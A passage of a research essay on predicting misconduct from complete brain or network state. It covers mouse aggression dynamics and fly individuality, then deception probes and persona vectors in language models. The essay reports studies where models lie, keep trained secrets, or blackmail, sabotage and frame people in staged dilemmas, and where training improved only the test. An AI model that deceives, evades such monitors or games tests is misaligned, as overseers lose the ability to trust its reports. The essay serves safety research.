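dx/dt = −x/τ + input

Here x is the level of activity, and τ, the time constant, sets how slowly it fades after a provocation. After a minute, 55% of the activity remains if τ is 100 seconds, but only 5% if τ is 20 seconds. Mice with a longer τ spent more of their time attacking. Across 14 mice, τ explained 77% of this variation, far more than any brain marker has explained in the human studies of offending.

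This was not a forecast, however, because Nair and colleagues estimated τ from recordings of the mice's encounters with intruders. A mouse that fought more may have had a longer τ partly because it was fighting. They had not expected the correlation, and unexpected correlations often turn out weaker when others repeat the study. With 14 animals, the plausible range runs from about 42% to 92%.

Small samples can make a relationship look much stronger than it is. In *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* (Goltermann, Winter and colleagues, 2026), tissue density at one spot in the brain had no relation to body mass index in the full group of 3,401 people, but in one of the many samples of 25 that the researchers drew from this group, the two appeared to share 43% of their variation. Chance alone is unlikely to produce 77% in 14 mice,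 but the true figure could be a good deal lower.

*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) investigated what makes the activity persist. The researchers held mice still and let them watch other mice fight, which engages mostly the same neurons as fighting does. After removing the fighters, they used light to activate five of the neurons behind the slow activity. The activity built up with repeated pulses and faded slowly, as the equation implies. In eight mice, the strength of the connections among these neurons explained 87% of the variation in τ measured after the third pulse, and 59% after the first.

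Vinograd and colleagues infer that connection strength might underlie differences in aggressiveness, since it goes with τ and τ goes with aggression. Correlations don't always chain together like this. If A correlates with B at a, and B with C at b, the correlation between A and C can be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The two results correspond to correlations of 0.93 and 0.88, which would guarantee a correlation of at least 0.65 between connection strength and aggressiveness. But with so few mice, the true correlations could be as low as about 0.65 each, and the guaranteed minimum would then fall below zero. Because the researchers had chosen only males that attacked an intruder in an earlier test, the study also could not show whether connection strength separates attackers from peaceful mice, as a screening measure would need to do.

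These results still give some hope of finding new variables. The mice were inbred and genetically identical, so a gene test would have found no difference between them, and a conventional brain scan could not have measured the connections.

But an emulation might lack the variable. Modelling by Vinograd and colleagues suggests that the activity persists because of chemical signals that last about 20 seconds, which ordinary fast synapses could not replace. Full state access covers only the variables that a model includes. An emulation built with fast synapses alone might have no slow activity to read, and it might also calm down sooner than the original did.

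The level of activity x and the time constant τ would be useful for different decisions. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, a review, describes activity that stays high for minutes after an intruder leaves, during which a mouse is quicker to attack a second intruder. An operator deciding whether to pause an angry emulation would want to know x. Screeners would want τ, or something like it, because x changes from minute to minute. It may also depend on conditions that engineers would set. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* links attacks on mouse pups to hunger and hormonal state, and an emulation would be hungry only if somebody modelled hunger.

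One measure of aggression may not be enough, even for mice. *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2* (Goodwin, Anumolu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive aggression from aggression that a mouse finds rewarding and will press a lever for. An emulation that seeks out victims could be more worrying than one that is slow to calm down.

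### Individual differences in flies

Fruit flies allow larger samples and more precise measurement, although the best results concern walking and smell instead of aggression. Flies placed between two unreachable black stripes walk back and forth between them. Some walk almost straight and others meander, and each fly keeps its style for days. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, traced part of the difference to neurons that connect the two sides of the visual system. Chance during development makes this wiring more lopsided in some flies than in others, and flies with more lopsided wiring walk straighter. In 103 flies, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.67, which corresponds to 45% of the variation. The correlation disappeared when the researchers silenced the neurons, so the wiring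 is a causal marker. The lopsidedness is not inherited, so a genetic test would have missed it.

*A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* (Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues, 2025) examined which of two unpleasant smells each fly preferred. The team recorded responses in the sensory neurons and in the neurons one step further into the brain. The sensory neurons' responses explained almost none of the variation in preference. The next neurons' responses explained 15% of it in the 47 flies used to build the model and 31% in a separate test group, or 20% overall. The test group makes this better evidence of prediction than the mouse correlations.

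Churgin and colleagues also estimated that they would have found 46% without measurement error or changes during the experiment, with a plausible range from 6% to 90%. Noise corrections can be this uncertain when samples are small, and reporting only the corrected figure makes a predictor sound much better than the evidence warrants.

Neither the fly nor the mouse studies used a neural measure to predict how an animal would behave in a new setting. In *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mathejczyk, Knief and colleagues (2026) show why that test is needed. They put 400 flies in round arenas and Y-shaped mazes, at two temperatures, in the light and in the dark. Flies' walking speeds correlated at more than 0.8 between the two temperatures and between light and dark, but at only 0.09 between the arena and the maze.

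The averages did not reveal this reordering. Warmth made the flies more active on average but left their rank order mostly intact, while changing the arena barely affected the averages but scrambled the order. Averages could mislead screeners in the same way. Even if the first hundred emulations behaved as well on average as their originals had, the safest originals might not have become the safest emulations.

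Mathejczyk and colleagues measured only behaviour, so a neural measure might still predict a fly's walking speed both on open floors and in narrow corridors. It would have to capture how each fly responds to each setting, because a single number for "fast" or "slow" would not predict both speeds.

### Too few examples to learn from

Suppose a laboratory emulates ten people, five of whom turn out to be dangerous, and researchers look for a synapse that is strong in those five and weak in the others. If each synapse is equally likely to be strong or weak in each person, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting all ten. A brain with 170 trillion synapses would contain about 166 billion that fit by chance. Even with 40 people there would be about 155, and each would look like a perfect predictor but have no predictive value. Combinations of synapses would produce many more.

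This search also assumes that every brain has the same synapses, so that researchers can compare them one by one. Flies come close in some respects. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that the strong connections in two fly maps largely agree, but that the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need to learn about smells, vary widely. In people, too, the circuits that store learned information may be the hardest to match between brains. Researchers would need quantities that mean the same thing in everyone, as τ might.

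They would also need labelled examples, meaning brains whose later conduct is known. Full state access supplies much more information about each brain but no extra labels. Copying adds little, because copies of one person mostly repeat the same example. Suppose five originals have 200 copies each, making 1,000 emulations. If the correlation ρ between the conduct of two copies of the same person is 0.9, then by the formula given earlier for copies, the emulations are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.9), or about 5.6 unrelated people. Making a million copies of each would not help, because the figure can never exceed the number of originals divided by ρ, which is also about 5.6. With six people, a correlation has to be above 0.8 to be statistically significant.

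Copying a person would be much more useful for predicting which of the copies will become antisocial. Their synapses match exactly at the start, so researchers could compare the copies that began to steal with those that did not and look for what had changed. But a warning sign found in one person's copies might not predict stealing in another's.

A search without a theory could need a huge number of originals. In an influential analysis, Scott Marek, Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues concluded that studies testing brain measures against behaviour one at a time need thousands of participants to give repeatable results. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, found that the method behind this estimate was biased, and estimated that the number needed is in the tens of thousands. Models that combine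 many measures may need fewer participants.

Collecting more data on each person only partly substitutes for studying more people. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* reports that when researchers divided a total of 6,000 minutes of scanning among different numbers of people, predictions of cognitive ability became less accurate as they scanned fewer people for longer. Full state access would be an extreme case of this trade-off, because the first laboratories would have complete data on only a handful of brains.

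Researchers with a good theory need to study fewer people. If they already suspected that τ mattered, they could test τ alone and ignore the synapses. If its correlation with later misconduct were 0.6, they would need only about 20 originals, instead of the 85 needed for a correlation of 0.3.

### Events outside the person

Predictions about people's lives can be poor even when the data are very detailed. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for the other outcomes. They were only slightly better than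 the predictions of a model with four variables.

None of those variables came from inside a brain, so the teams may have lacked something important. But an eviction also depends on the landlord's decisions, which even a complete reading of the tenant's brain would not reveal. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for a follow-up published in 2024. They distinguished error that no method could remove with the available information from error caused by learning from too few examples. They concluded that life outcomes will often remain unpredictable even with large data sets and complex algorithms.

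An emulation's operators could record everything that happened to it. Researchers could then compare emulations that had faced the same temptations, to see more easily what distinguished those that gave in. Operators could also update their forecasts as events happened. Screeners deciding whether to scan an applicant would gain little from this, because they must decide before any of those events happen.

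Controlling the environment would help more. Suppose that lasting dispositions account for 30% of the variation in misconduct and outside events for 70%. If operators halved the variation due to events, dispositions would account for 30 / (30 + 35), or 46%, of the remaining variation. The correlation between a perfect measure of disposition and misconduct would then rise from 0.55 to 0.68. But an emulation in tightly controlled surroundings could do fewer jobs, and a predictor that worked there might fail elsewhere, as a fly's speed in the arena failed to predict its speed in the maze.

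Uniform surroundings would not keep identical minds alike either. Hassan (2026), in *How experience shapes individuality*, notes that animals with almost no genetic variation still differ in behaviour as much as genetically diverse ones do. Hassan's article is a commentary on *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality* (Manna, Brea and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment on flies from 90 genetic backgrounds. Flies of each background grew up under the same conditions and explored identical mazes at the same time. Some received a mild shock whenever they chose green, and the others had nothing to learn. Learning changed how individuals of the same background differed from each other, and often their differences no longer followed a bell curve. Simulated flies matched the real ones best when they could learn from reward and punishment.

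Learning can have this effect because an animal's choices determine what it experiences next. In a simple model, every copy of an accountant starts with two habits, doing the work properly and taking a shortcut, each with a strength of one. A copy chooses between them at random, with probabilities proportional to their strengths, and each choice adds one to the strength of the chosen habit. After many choices, the share of shortcuts is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The starting state explains none of the differences between the copies, because they all started the same. The first k choices explain k / (k + 2) of the variance in the long-run share, which is 83% for the first ten.

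Real habits are less sensitive to chance than this, and an employer who caught the first shortcut would change the outcome. But if the applicant's emulation learned in a similar way, ten early decisions could predict its copies' behavior better than a perfect reading of the state they all started from.

### Which predictors should improve most

Removing noise should improve measures of brain activity during tasks more than measures of brain structure or gene variants, which are already good. Measures of how a brain responds over time, such as how long anger lasts, might improve even more, since researchers can hardly measure such responses in people today. Warnings about the next few minutes or days should also become much better, because few outside events can intervene in so short a time and minor misconduct would supply new labelled examples every week. Forecasts of a single catastrophic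 act many years ahead should improve least, because there would be almost no examples to learn from and much could happen in between.

Researchers could test much of this in mice before anyone builds an emulation. They would measure heart rate, hormones and brain structure in about 130 males not selected for aggression. They would estimate τ while each mouse watched a fight, so that the estimate did not depend on the mouse's own fighting. After publishing their predictions, they would record every encounter and count attacks over several months, with half the mice in familiar cages and half in very different surroundings.

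They would then add information to the predictions in stages, first one reading of each conventional marker, then the average of ten readings, then τ, and finally the record of encounters. The rise in explained variation at each stage would indicate how much of the original weakness came from noise in the markers, from a missing variable and from outside events. They would compare attack counts from odd and even weeks to measure the reliability of the outcome. With 65 mice in each setting, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting that τ had raised the explained variation from 10% to 20%.

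If τ improved prediction as much in the new surroundings as in the familiar cages, researchers would have good reason to look for something similar in human emulations. If it helped only in the familiar cages, better access to the brain would have improved prediction only where the mice's behaviour was already easy to observe.

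## What complete access has shown in artificial neural networks

Researchers can record from only some of a mouse's neurons, but they already have access to the full state of artificial neural networks, such as large language models. These networks are the only complex agents for which they have such access, so they provide the best evidence of how useful it is by itself.

Language models differ from emulated minds in ways that limit the comparison. A language model's character comes from learning to predict text and then from further training on examples and rewards, whereas an emulation's would come from a human life. A language model also has a simpler architecture, in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers and the state after each layer is a list of numbers. Researchers can make it produce thousands of honest and dishonest replies in an afternoon and label every one.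 Because a language model has no human original with a known record, studying it cannot show whether a measurement made before emulation would stay valid afterwards. It can show only how much researchers learn about conduct by examining the system that produces it.

### How researchers train a probe

Most of this work uses probes, the simple classifiers that researchers have also used to study whether models recognise tests. Training a probe to detect deception takes four steps:

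1. Researchers have the model make honest and deceptive statements, often the same sentence under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive. They record the activity at one layer and average it over the words.
2. They find weights that give the deceptive statements higher scores than the honest ones.
3. They score a large number of ordinary replies and set a threshold that only 1% of them exceed.
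4. They test the probe on new cases without changing the weights or the threshold.

The score is a weighted sum of the activities,

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where each z is the average activity of one variable and each w is its weight. Suppose there are only two variables, which average 2 and 5 in honest statements and 6 and 4 in deceptive ones. The simplest weights are the differences between these averages, 4 and −1. A typical honest statement then scores 4 × 2 − 5 = 3, and a typical deceptive one scores 4 × 6 − 4 = 20. If 1% of ordinary replies score above 14, that becomes the threshold. A new reply with activities of 5 and 4 scores 16, so the probe flags it.

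Llama 3.3 70B, which many of these studies use, has 8,192 variables at each layer, so many different weightings of those variables fit a small training set perfectly. The search for a telltale synapse in ten emulated people has the same weakness.

Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, apply the same arithmetic to character traits and are the closest thing in a language model to a marker of callousness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference in average activity between two groups of replies. Researchers can generate both groups from a plain description of the trait. They can then monitor the trait by scoring new activity, or suppress it by subtracting the vector while the model runs.

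### Familiar kinds of lie

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported in 2025 that their probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at Britain's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold for flagging a reply as deceptive. The code pooled the scores of individual words from all the ordinary replies, when it should have first averaged them within each reply. With the correct threshold, the probe detected 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test. The correction changed the threshold but not how well the probe ranked the replies.

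Even the corrected figure is much better than anything in the research on offenders. The best model of Steele and colleagues correctly identified 83% of the men who were rearrested, but it also flagged 29% of those who were not. The tasks are very different, though, since the probe detects a lie while the network is telling it and the brain scans were used to predict rearrest years ahead.

A false alarm rate of 1% can still be too high when lies are rare, just as most people flagged by a test for rare offenders would be harmless. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, only about one flagged reply in fifteen would be a lie. Habitual liars would be easier to identify. In 1,000 statements, an honest emulation would trigger about 10 flags, while one that lied 5% of the time would trigger about 46. This assumes that false alarms are equally common for everyone. If some honest people's brains resembled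 those of liars, testing more statements would only make the evidence against them look stronger.

Cooney and colleagues also tested 31 open models on trivia questions that the models could answer correctly, using 64 prompts to make them lie. The Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest replies it passed) was 0.84. Probes and other detectors generally did better on more capable models. If that holds for brains, an emulation's human intelligence would not necessarily make its lies harder to detect.

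### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

A probe can lose much of its validity on new kinds of lies, even in the same model. For *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six sets of honest and dishonest replies and tested each on the other five. Five of the sets came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced themselves. On Llama, the average AUC was 0.983 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.732 on the others. The probes lost just over half of their advantage over chance, compared with about a quarter for the risk tool FoVOx in a new group of people. In 6 of the 30 pairs of training and test sets, the probe did worse than chance.

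One set contains replies in which the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. A probe trained on instructed lies and read at layer 20 had an AUC of 0.109 on this set, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained the same way but read at layer 40 had an AUC of 0.936, but with the usual threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies. Researchers with labelled examples could choose the better layer and move the threshold. Researchers without such examples would risk the same mistake as a screener who applied the cingulate rule to the women in New Mexico without knowing that its sign had changed.

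Some probes fail because they detect a proxy for lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes evidence that probes can confuse lying with negation. Al Zami and colleagues found a similar problem with persona directions, which they built by having models play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activities. Their main version needed no labelled lies. Its average AUC was about 0.90 on both Llama and Gemma, but only 0.76 on Mistral and 0.44 on Qwen. A version built from characters who deny what they know flagged 88% of Llama's lies about dangerous knowledge, but also 95% of its honest denials, because it was detecting the words "I do not know". Among replies with identical wording, the persona directions had AUCs of about 0.72, which the best random directions also reached.

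The researchers had more success when they started from the theory that such a denial is false when the model knows the answer. They wrote the same denial after every question and compared the activity on questions the model could answer with the activity on questions nobody could. The resulting direction distinguished lies from identically worded honest replies with an AUC of 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral. It succeeded only narrowly on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where the test included only 34 lies.

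Full access also let Al Zami and colleagues test directly whether the main persona direction affects conduct. They added it to Llama's activity in 27 role-plays that gave the model a reason to hide an unwelcome fact. The model's average disclosure score, where 1 means full disclosure, fell from 0.48 to 0.20. So the direction can change conduct even though it is a poor guide to whether a given denial is true. The altered replies took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have reduced disclosure by changing the model's style.

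More varied training examples sometimes help. On Llama, probes trained on five sets of lies averaged 0.85 on the remaining set, compared with 0.73 for probes trained on a single set. But adding more varied role-play questions did not improve the persona directions, and Cooney and colleagues found that more varied training data slightly lowered the Apollo-style probe's median accuracy. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of each set's honest replies, none of the six detectors they tested caught half the lies on any of the four models.

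### Lies that come from training

Most of these lies came from an instruction or a situation in the prompt. An emulation's lies would more often come from motives developed over a lifetime. To approximate this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to keep a secret without being told to in the prompt. One kind of model reasons privately that its user is a woman. When it is asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine ending, but it denies having any information about the user's gender.

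The Apollo-style probe's AUC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these trained lies, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model, so outdated probe weights can't explain the drop.

The researchers then prompted an ordinary model to keep the same secret about gender. The Apollo-style probe did badly here too, with an AUC of 0.68, so its poor performance was partly due to the kind of lie. A second probe, which reads the activity when a model answers the question "Did you lie?", had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted secret but only 0.75 across the trained models. It seems to have had trouble with lies that came from training rather than from a prompt. Screeners would face both problems if they developed a probe by asking emulations to tell small lies in a laboratory, then used it to look for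 a fraud that somebody had wanted to commit for years.

Some of the apparent failures may come from bad labels. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue, but it may only have learned a reflex. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven earlier families of trained models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. In one part of Liars' Bench, a reviewing model disputed the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. Researchers can only test their probes on lies that some other method can already reveal, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself lie detection.

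The best detector of lies a language model had been trained to tell was a second language model that read the first one's written reasoning, which an emulated brain would not produce. This detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen cases in which the secret appeared in that reasoning.

### Training that improves only the test

Tests of behaviour can lose their validity in much the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied staged dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of refusing similar temptations reduced its misconduct rate from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

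But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

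The parallel with biological markers is fairly close. The test was informative about models that had not been trained for it, just as cingulate activity was informative about the first 96 prisoners. Among models that had been trained for it, a low score no longer showed that a model would behave well elsewhere. More generally, any reading may stop tracking a trait once people use it as a target for selection or editing, because they can change the reading without changing the trait.

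Kutasov and colleagues also found training that did carry over. They trained the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, a task quite unlike the test. This improved the test score as much as the larger set of refusals had, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and produced better results in the audits too.

That success is not typical, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model's earlier training can also determine what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues gave two models identical training in good conduct after each had read different documents about the values it should have, and the models could come to hold different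 values. Two applicants with equally clean records might likewise have different reasons for behaving well, and behave differently once those reasons no longer applied.

### Whether a brain would be harder to read

Researchers have complete access to artificial networks but do not completely understand them. Anthropic's interpretability team, which Lindsey writes for, used to aim mainly to explain fully how networks work. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misconduct that a model does not put into words. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, as Smith and other members explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These changes suggest that operators of an emulation should expect useful partial readings long before they can read its motives in general.

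Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in even the largest models. In the last layer of an older image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements in design raised the figure to 99–100%. If he is right, this is better news for artificial networks than for emulations, because engineers who redesigned the applicant's brain to make it easier to interpret would no longer be emulating her.

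A brain would probably be harder to probe for other reasons too. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point have matching variables, which different people's brains lack. A probe reads one list of numbers per word, but a brain's state also includes the timing of spikes and slow chemical signals. An emulation would also keep learning, so a probe might need refitting within months.

Researchers would, however, start with much better ideas about what to look for in a person than in a language model. They know that people feel guilt, resent insults, fear exposure and make excuses. They also have decades of evidence from brain injuries and animal experiments about which regions to examine. It is often easier, too, to establish what a person believes, which is a major difficulty with language models. If the applicant's emulation took money yesterday, remembers taking it and denies it today,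 it is lying. Operators could restore the same saved state many times, let some copies take the money and others not, and compare the brain activity behind identical denials. This would resemble the most successful part of Al Zami and colleagues' work, but with a real theft instead of trivia.

However, psychology's hypotheses about the brain have not always been good, as the unexpected results on cortical surface area and on women's responses to mistakes showed. Finer measurements might support some of these hypotheses or show that they were wrong.

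Psychology's advantage should therefore be greatest for lies about particular events, where operators can arrange the truth and repeat the test. A lasting disposition is harder to detect because the first laboratories would have few people to study. The first attempts to read character from emulated brains will probably be less accurate than today's deception probes are on familiar lies, and may generalise no better.

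### From detecting lies to forecasting conduct

Researchers could run a test closer to screening by training about 85 small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Versions of a single model would be too much like copies of one person. Before giving the models any work, the researchers would score each for dishonesty with a persona vector and with ordinary behavioural tests. They would then publish two sets of forecasts, one based on the behavioural tests alone and one that also used the persona vector scores.

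The models would then do several kinds of work, some similar to the tests and some very different, and the researchers would count verifiable acts of deception. If the internal readings improved the forecasts in the unfamiliar work, the case for using similar readings to decide which emulations to copy or trust would be much stronger. If they helped only in the familiar work, operators could use them as an alarm in situations they had already studied, but not to judge how an emulation would behave in new ones.
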